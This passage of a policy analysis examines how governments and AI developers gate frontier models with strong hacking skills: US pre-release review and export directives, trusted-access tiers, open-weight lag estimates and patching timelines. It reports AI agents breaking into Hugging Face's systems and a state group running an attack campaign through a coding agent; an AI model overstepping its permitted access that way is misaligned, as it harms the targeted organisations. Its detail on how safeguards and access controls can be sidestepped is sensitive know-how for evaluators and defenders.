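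The White House did publicise a separate agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord concerns how companies supervise their own models, and publishing it did not reveal the criteria for a covered frontier model.

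### Cooperation or licensing

On its face, the framework is cooperative. The order contains no penalty for developers that decline to take part, and Trump cited no statute that would let him impose one. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called it "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats refusal as a real possibility and warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline.

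Developers also have their own reasons to join. They get an early warning about vulnerabilities and a say in who the trusted partners are. Just Security adds that joining lets the leading companies use the government's authority to keep smaller rivals out.

Those who call the programme licensing point to what happened after the order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department issued the directive that took Anthropic's models offline. Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit its launch, and OpenAI agreed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the programme is "'voluntary' in name only", and the law-firm note on Mondaq also expected participation to be nearly mandatory in practice. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies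 in conflict with the administration.

The order's disclaimer, in section 3(c), states only that section 3 itself does not authorise licensing, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. For the Anthropic directive, the Commerce Department relied on export controls, which predate the order. The think tank therefore goes too far in calling the directive a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. But this reading should not reassure developers, because it means the government can run a voluntary review while keeping a compulsory power in reserve.

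"Licensing in practice" seems a fair description of what happened with GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to launch, the government asked it to hold back, and the broad launch waited for government approval, which came twelve days later. But this is a single case from before the framework, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have refused the request if Anthropic's models had stayed online. A formal licensing system would also give developers things OpenAI lacked, such as published criteria and usually a way to appeal.

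### China's compulsory gate

China has required checks on generative AI services before public launch since August 2023. Under interim measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most public chatbots. The regulator had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so a government can evidently run compulsory checks on a large scale.

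The tests have public pass marks, so a company can check its own results before it files. Under a technical standard of February 2024, a company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from subversion of the state to discrimination and theft of trade secrets. It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. In separate samples, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer.

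However, the Chinese tests mainly measure what a service will tell its users, while AISI's simulation measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. A model able to take over a corporate network could pass the Chinese assessment by giving acceptable answers and refusing the right questions. The measures also exempt developers that don't offer their models to the public in China, so a developer could avoid filing by keeping such a model off the domestic market.

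## The case for screening users instead of models

A capability test can show that a model is good at hacking, but not who will use it or why. If Osprey finds a flaw in a hospital's network, the hospital's security team can repair the flaw, and a criminal gang can use it to break in. Both might type the same request. Supporters of user screening therefore argue that the developer should ask who wants access and what they intend to do with it.

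OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) applies this argument to the company's own models. OpenAI argues that risk depends on the user, the evidence that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model. It adds that safeguards cannot wait for a single future threshold, because existing models already hack better when given better software and more computing time.

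A yes-or-no verdict on a model also wastes its good uses. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in roughly two months. If a gate had kept the model from everyone, they would have had to find those flaws some other way. If Anthropic had released it to everyone, attackers could have searched for the same flaws. (The count is Anthropic's own, and finding a flaw doesn't fix it. The company says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching.)

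Some invented numbers show how much screening could gain. Suppose 1,000 people want Osprey's full hacking skills and 10 of them are criminals. Each honest user produces a benefit of 1, and each criminal does harm of 200. Giving everyone access produces a benefit of 990 and harm of 2,000, so a developer that can only give access to everyone or no one should withhold the model. If the developer instead checks applicants and admits 80 per cent of the honest ones and one of the criminals, the benefit is 792 and the harm is 200, a net gain of 592. If the check admitted four criminals, the harm would be 800, slightly more than the benefit, so the argument depends on how well real checks work.

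### One model, two versions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of this design. The developer first tests whether a model has a dangerous capability. If it does, the developer can restrict access to vetted groups and particular uses, and add restrictions for users who often trigger its monitors. The developer therefore still needs a capability test to decide when to start screening users.

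According to the paper, removing the dangerous skill would be ideal, but the techniques for doing it have not worked well so far and may damage too many good uses. So developers instead train one model and put different controls around it. Anthropic sells Fable and Mythos under separate names, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model.

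Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with safeguards that automatically passed certain requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). These requests concerned hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). Vetted users got Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

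The last step is a permission check when somebody asks for a sensitive capability. OpenAI has built one into Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. After OpenAI approves an organisation, an administrator still has to enable access for particular employees or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, the user must also turn on a switch that is off by default. A program that uses the API has to name the access tier in its request. Without permission, or with the switch off, the ordinary refusals apply.

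If Osprey's developer copied this system, a penetration tester at the Ohio consultancy could ask for a working exploit, but a colleague in marketing would be refused. For Thursday's request for a way into the hospital's records, the developer would still have needed to check the request itself, because that account had permission.

Developers can also tighten controls for users they distrust. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a setting that makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of hacking requests from accounts the company considers higher risk.

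Another option is to give users only the model's results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning product that runs Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never writes a prompt for Mythos, so a malicious customer has much less chance to steer it towards an attack.

Anthropic's published scores suggest that the controls can be fairly selective. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards. But Anthropic published only Mythos 5.2's scores on its two hacking benchmarks, so the published results don't show how much an honest security researcher loses by using Fable.

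### Project Glasswing and Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to a small group it had chosen, the members of Project Glasswing, which aimed to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

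On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, for a total of roughly 200. It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. It estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet its security requirements before getting access. The company consulted the US government before this expansion and said in August that it was continuing to expand the project in collaboration with the government.

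Two hundred members is a small start, since Anthropic estimated in the June announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It also wrote that it did not have safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, avoiding the need for precision by blocking hacking work that could serve either defence or attack.

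Security teams can now apply for Mythos and for looser safeguards on other models through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it covers | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Up to 75 |
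| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Up to 25 |

Anthropic decides who is admitted and reviews every application for the top tier with the US government. It does not give the total number of members. Extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with "stated malicious intent" remain banned in every tier, although competent criminals are unlikely to state their intent. Approval for security work does not remove the biology safeguards, so biologists apply through a separate programme.

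### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI started with a broader aim. It launched its trusted-access programme in February 2026 and announced in April that it was expanding it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. These figures were plans, and OpenAI's current rules don't include a count of participants. OpenAI has argued against restricting such models to a limited group of approved partners, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*.

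In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking repairs, and adults can apply as individuals. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, such as break-in tests, and only businesses and other organisations can apply, although a few individuals may have access as exceptions. OpenAI decides who gets access to each tier and considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

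The two tiers give very different access. Red is required for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which nearly always answers advanced hacking requests. Blue raises GPT-5.6 Sol's response rate on the same requests only from 1.5 to 2.0 per cent, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It removes the automatic filters around Sol, but the model itself still refuses most of these requests. An individual who goes through verification gets more help with everyday defence but almost none with advanced exploits.

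Access to Astra is more restricted. OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, and that only a small group of testers would have access to its advanced hacking functions at first. According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government and companies in the trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

OpenAI planned to extend these functions through Daybreak Blue, but its current rules are tighter. A Blue user gets fewer refusals from Astra only inside an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red, and an independent researcher with Blue gets the same refusals as the public. For the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, the user must have Red approved and switched on. Even with Red, an organisation needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's specialised security model.

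### Different versions for different countries

Governments could apply the same design to whole countries. The US weights rule of 2025 sorted recipients largely by where they were headquartered, but it didn't propose giving them different models. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) predicts that the United States will move towards doing so. For example, American users might get the newest Osprey with all its skills, while Japanese users got it six months later and users in a less trusted country got a weaker version under closer monitoring.

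The article compares this to arms exports, in which the United States has sometimes kept the best equipment and sold allies a more limited version. A fighter aircraft changes little after delivery, but a provider can keep altering a hosted model or withdraw it. The United States could use that control to deny rivals its most advanced capabilities while American companies kept selling slightly older models worldwide. Those sales would pay for new models and keep foreign customers on American systems.

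Country is weak evidence of what a particular person intends. The bank in Singapore may be harmless, and the person trying to get into the hospital was using an account in Ohio. Grading by country makes more sense if the aim is to stop a rival state from gaining an advantage, because the users of concern are then that state's companies and agencies.

It could also drive allies away. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access to Anthropic's models under the June directive. Legion alleges that the loss significantly affected its business. An ally that expects more such orders has a reason to build its own models or buy Chinese ones.

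Chicago Policy Review therefore recommends that the United States agree with its allies in advance on what determines each ally's level of access, when the United States may restrict it, and how the ally is protected against a sudden cut-off. In return, allies with better access would adopt common security standards, report incidents, control who uses the models and limit onward transfers. Such an agreement would help companies in allied countries plan, but honest users elsewhere would gain little.

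### Who gets chosen

Large companies and friends of the government may find it easier to get access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, IBM, KPMG and PwC among the members of the company's partner programme. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco are also members, as well as launch partners in Glasswing. Partners can use the models in services for their customers, but the customers don't get direct access to the models. A small security firm that OpenAI turns down could end up buying help from a competitor that OpenAI accepted.

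The companies that choose members also have a commercial interest in whom they admit. Fortune reports that OpenAI considers sales for cyber defence a critical source of revenue. The government also helps select members, which raises the same worry about political favouritism as its role in choosing partners for the pre-release review, though the published member lists don't show any. Large firms run much of the software that most needs protection, so a fair process would probably have admitted many of them anyway.

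Defenders of trusted access can reply that published entry criteria and a right of appeal would deal with most of this. In April, OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and wrote that nobody should centrally decide who gets to defend themselves. Its current rules fall short of that promise. An applicant can prove its identity, but would struggle to prove that it can strengthen an ecosystem, and a famous company would probably find that easier than an unknown one.

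Anthropic's criteria for Red Team Access are much closer to what the reply requires. A security firm can qualify for consideration with recent public credit for finding a flaw or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without either can show that it registered at least a year ago, publicly describes its testing services, employs at least two certified testers and has a recent report, contract or client reference. The Ohio consultancy could check these points before applying. But meeting them doesn't guarantee approval, and the consultancy would need a second approval before using the model for client work.

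Neither company describes an appeal process. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps a firm that forgot a document but not one that thinks Anthropic judged it unfairly. A real appeal would require Anthropic to give its reasons and let someone who wasn't involved in the original decision review them.

The reply seems right about arbitrary refusals, and its proposal would also make political favouritism easier to detect. It would not make the criteria neutral, since a good security firm that opened four months ago would still fail the one-year test. Criminals could also use the published criteria to learn which documents to obtain. And if the government ordered a developer to exclude a company, the developer's appeal process could not overrule the order.

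### Why downloads escape the design

Nobody can screen users this way once anyone can download the weights. The permission check runs on the developer's servers, which a person with a copy of the model doesn't have to contact. The developer could require an identity document before the first download, but the recipient could then give the weights to someone the developer hasn't checked.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. If Anthropic published the weights of only Fable, the public version, anyone who downloaded them could strip out the safeguards and use the capabilities that Anthropic reserves for vetted users. To publish a safe version, a developer would have to remove the dangerous skills from the weights, which Shah and colleagues say has proved elusive.

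Both companies expect their restrictions to give defenders only a limited head start. When OpenAI launched its first trusted-access pilot, it predicted in *Trusted access for cyber* that many models with hacking skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

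## The case that substitutes defeat any gate

If Anthropic was right that other companies would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, its checks on who may use Mythos will keep those abilities from attackers for about that long. Sceptics say the same of control lists, capability tests and trusted access alike. Their argument has four steps:

- Someone whom a developer turns away can get a comparable model elsewhere, now or soon.
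- Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer decide who uses it.
- A gate therefore fails to stop determined attackers, while lawful users put up with delays, applications and sudden losses of access.
- Some lawful users move to suppliers with weaker safeguards, so more AI use goes unsupervised than before.

The argument can also succeed only in part. If substitutes arrive late, a gate buys time, and if few users leave, it costs little.

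In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, an article for the website Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) apply the argument to the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. They write that within days the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model with few licence conditions. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open model Qwen, and the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They call all three announcements responses to American policy. The advertising may well have been a response, but GLM-5.2 itself can't have been, because such a model takes months to build.

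Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more generally that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people turn to informal channels or to providers outside Western regulation, where auditors see much less. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an attack, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign, but if the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no AI provider would have been in a position to notice.

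Gomes's evidence for this displacement is indirect. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The US Justice Department also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. People do evade bans, but the survey concerned employers' bans and the smuggling concerned hardware. Neither shows that users whom a model developer turned away went on to use a less safe model.

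These writers still support some controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser would keep American models open to the world but regulate them at home. They point out that more than 700 Chinese models had completed the compulsory filing by the end of 2025, and that this requirement didn't stop China's industry from moving fast. Gomes wants checks built into chips that could verify what the chips are running and limit unverified work. If this worked, a model could be gated even after it was downloaded. But chips already in use lack the feature, and small models run on ordinary computers.

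### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in time. They find the closed model that a new open model roughly matches on a set of tests, then count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general ability. On that index, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026 (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). In October 2025, Epoch estimated the gap at about three months (topic page, *Open-weight models*).

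UK AISI measured hacking separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it had fewer simulated networks to test on.

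DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, was level with American models about two months old, according to DeepSeek's own results. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested it in April across five fields, including hacking, software and mathematics, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. On a software test that CAISI built and kept private, DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and Opus 60. Developers can tune a model to public tests, or train on the answers by accident. CAISI had also committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found that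 open models lag further on private tests, by 8 to 10 months compared with 4 to 6 months on public ones.

CAISI combined its results much as an examiner compares pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task depends only on θ − δ. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time, so a gap of eight months can mean a large difference in what a model gets done.

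CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in general ability and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Those dates imply lags of about six and four months, respectively. An open model can therefore be closer to the frontier in a field that worries governments than it is overall.

More recent figures don't show a clear trend. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 at the level of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

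| Evaluator | Open model | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open models from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

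On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, only 93 days behind closed models. Yet it scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, another combined measure, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. These findings can both be true because a lag in days measures how long an open model took to reach an old score, and a closed model may have scored much higher since. For the same reason, the UK institute warned that its estimated lag of 4 to 7 months did not predict when open models would match the leap it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

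Some tests show no lag. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws that a security firm had planted in web applications, more than any of five closed models. But the firm tested no Anthropic models, and refusals may have lowered the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version refuses most advanced hacking requests.

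The claim that comparable models are already available is therefore wrong for the strongest closed models on most tests. It is much safer to say that comparable models become available within a year, at least for past levels of ability.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, while the weights were still private, British and American testers published a joint study of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed.

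The evaluators used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task concerns a real flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit in stages, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any commands on the victim's machine.

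Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent on the same benchmark two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points means little. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The evaluators also ran Kimi K3 ten times on the simulated corporate network.

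| Model | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American closed models | 28.5 | Up to 6 or 7 of 10 |

Even one complete attack in ten matters, because an attacker can keep trying. But ten trials can't establish the true success rate, because one success is statistically consistent with anything from well under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

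The evaluators called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so Kimi K3's overall hacking score is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide margin of error. The simulated network also has no active defenders.

The sceptics can also point out that the American models were scored with their system-level safeguards off. An attacker with an ordinary account would face those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker may therefore prefer a weaker open model that tries over a stronger closed model that refuses, months before the open model catches up.

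Kimi K3 is too large to run on a home computer. Woodward and Rogoyski give its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each, the weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. Most attackers would have to rent servers or use somebody else's copy, and whoever supplies those could check these customers.

### What defenders can do with the delay

Supporters of gates can accept that substitutes will come and still value the months before they arrive. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

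Firefox shows how quickly some software flaws can be found and fixed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months.

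Many organisations install fixes much more slowly. Suppose the makers of three products get early access to Osprey on the same day, and an open model with the same skills appears either 120 or 210 days later. Each maker takes 30 days to find the serious flaws. The makers of a browser and a hospital records system need another 60 days to write, test and ship the fixes, while the maker of an industrial controller needs 150. Half the remaining browser users install the update each week, while half the remaining hospitals and factories install theirs every 90 days. These figures are invented, but the differences between the products are realistic.

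| Product | Fix ships | Still unpatched at 4 months | Still unpatched at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Day 90 | 5% | Almost none |
| Hospital records system | Day 90 | 79% | 40% |
| Industrial controller | Day 180 | 100% | 79% |

A four-month lag is long enough to protect the browser. Three more months would halve the share of hospitals that are exposed, but most factories would still be unprotected. The blogger jyn likewise writes in *a year to fix security* that the hard part remaining is deploying the fixes.

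Publishing a fix also creates a danger, because an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) took fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users and gave them to GLM-5.3. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The danger is at least as great with a closed model. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches.

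In the example, then, attackers might not have to wait for an open model as good as Osprey. A weaker model they already have could be enough to attack the hospitals from day 90, when the fix ships and nearly all of them are still unpatched. Early access would still protect the browser's users and anyone else who updates quickly, but it could bring forward the attack on a hospital that is slow to update.

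Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, which hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article responds that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The invented figures above support the critic's point for hospitals but not for browsers.

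The reply about delay seems right, but it supports only a temporary gate. Once people can download a model as good as Osprey, withholding Osprey protects almost nobody and still burdens the honest users who want it. BIS reasoned much the same way when it excluded closed models weaker than the best open one from its control on model weights.

### Whether a gate also slows the substitutes

American companies and officials may be able to delay rival models, though the sceptics assume they can't. Many observers believe that Chinese developers have improved their models by distilling American ones, though several of the developers deny it. Tom's Hardware reports that American companies have made distillation harder, and that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms. It estimates that the gap between American and Chinese models could grow to nine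 months, from between three and six.

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* similarly argues that China couldn't keep up without American help. If these accounts are right, restricting who can query a closed model may also delay its open substitute. However, the nine-month figure is a forecast, and the 93 days Raschka measured in December show no sign of such a delay yet.

Graylin and Rosenwasser, by contrast, argue that three years of chip controls pushed China to build cheaper, more self-sufficient systems, and that the gap narrowed. It did narrow on UK AISI's hacking tests, but Epoch's two estimates put the gap in general capabilities at about three months and later about four. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the controls.

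Chinese developers also sometimes delay their releases. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A two-week delay is too short to change the argument, but it shows that the supplier of a substitute can gate its release too.

### Trust among allies

Opponents of restriction say that it makes allies trust the United States less. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the June directive caused a loss of trust "that will be difficult to repair", but they offer no survey or sales figures to support this.

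Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no remedy in their contracts. They advise smaller states to negotiate guarantees of access and to keep open models in reserve. Some customers were already considering open models. The security firm Hacktron lists export controls among its reasons for testing them, along with hidden restrictions that make a closed model quietly stop working for some tasks (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*).

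China is offering an alternative. On 17 July, President Xi Jinping promised cooperation on AI across Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new international organisation, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). The directive probably made such offers more attractive, though nobody seems to have counted how many customers left because of it.

Those who did switch to the leading Chinese models got weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-development tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

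### Foreign staff

The directive barred foreign nationals wherever they were, including inside the laboratories. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite a count by the think tank MacroPolo showing that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They add that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories were born abroad, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals keeps most of the laboratories' engineers from using their own best models.

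The share of a laboratory's staff who were born or trained abroad doesn't show how many a ban on foreign nationals would exclude. An engineer born in India may be a US citizen, and an American may have trained in Britain. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 700 were born abroad and 300 of those have become citizens. The ban would exclude 400 people, or 40 per cent. If it spared permanent residents, as the ordinary deemed export rule does, and 200 of the 400 had that status, it would exclude 20 per cent. Losing a fifth of its technical staff would still badly disrupt a laboratory, but the real share depends on citizenship and residence figures that Graylin and Rosenwasser don't give.

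### The move to Chinese models

OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to many different models, supplies the best-known evidence of changing use. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models had less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. (The two percentages may not be strictly comparable, since only the later one is limited to the top models.)

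Their article appeared on 1 July 2026, 19 days after the directive. Unless nearly all of the rise happened in those 19 days, the shift began before June. The directive may have sped it up, but showing that would take monthly figures from before and after it.

Price is a more obvious explanation for the earlier growth, since developers have a reason to choose a cheaper model even without an export ban. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In UK AISI's hacking tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28.

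OpenRouter's traffic is also a poor guide to the whole market. Its users can switch models easily, and customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in its figures. Revenue is divided very differently, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes those models as in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and many people still pay for them.

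## Whether export-control law reaches open release and API access

BIS draws its export-control authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the government had never enforced export controls against access to an AI model before its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. The directive lasted 18 days and no court ruled on it, so lawyers still have to argue from the text of the rules.

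### The directive and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It received a US government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive, from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use, but did not explain why these two models needed restricting.

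Anthropic described the letter as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, including its own employees. Lutnick had actually required a licence and explained how to apply for one, but this had nearly the same effect that evening because the requirement applied immediately and Anthropic had no licence. Anthropic also had no quick way to check nationality, so it turned both models off for everybody.

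Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). It lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only, and only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, stayed restricted. For the next four days, Anthropic could therefore let a Canadian engineer on its staff use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one to let her use Fable 5.

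On 30 June Lutnick removed the requirement for both models. In his third letter, quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), he relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

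Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it was still coordinating with the government about which further partners would get Mythos 5, although it no longer needed a licence for any of them. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, give the same dates for the start and end of the controls. (S&P Global (2026) calls the outcome a partial reversal, which fits the letter of 26 June but not the one of 30 June.)

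### The two grounds in the letter

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR, according to Mayer Brown.

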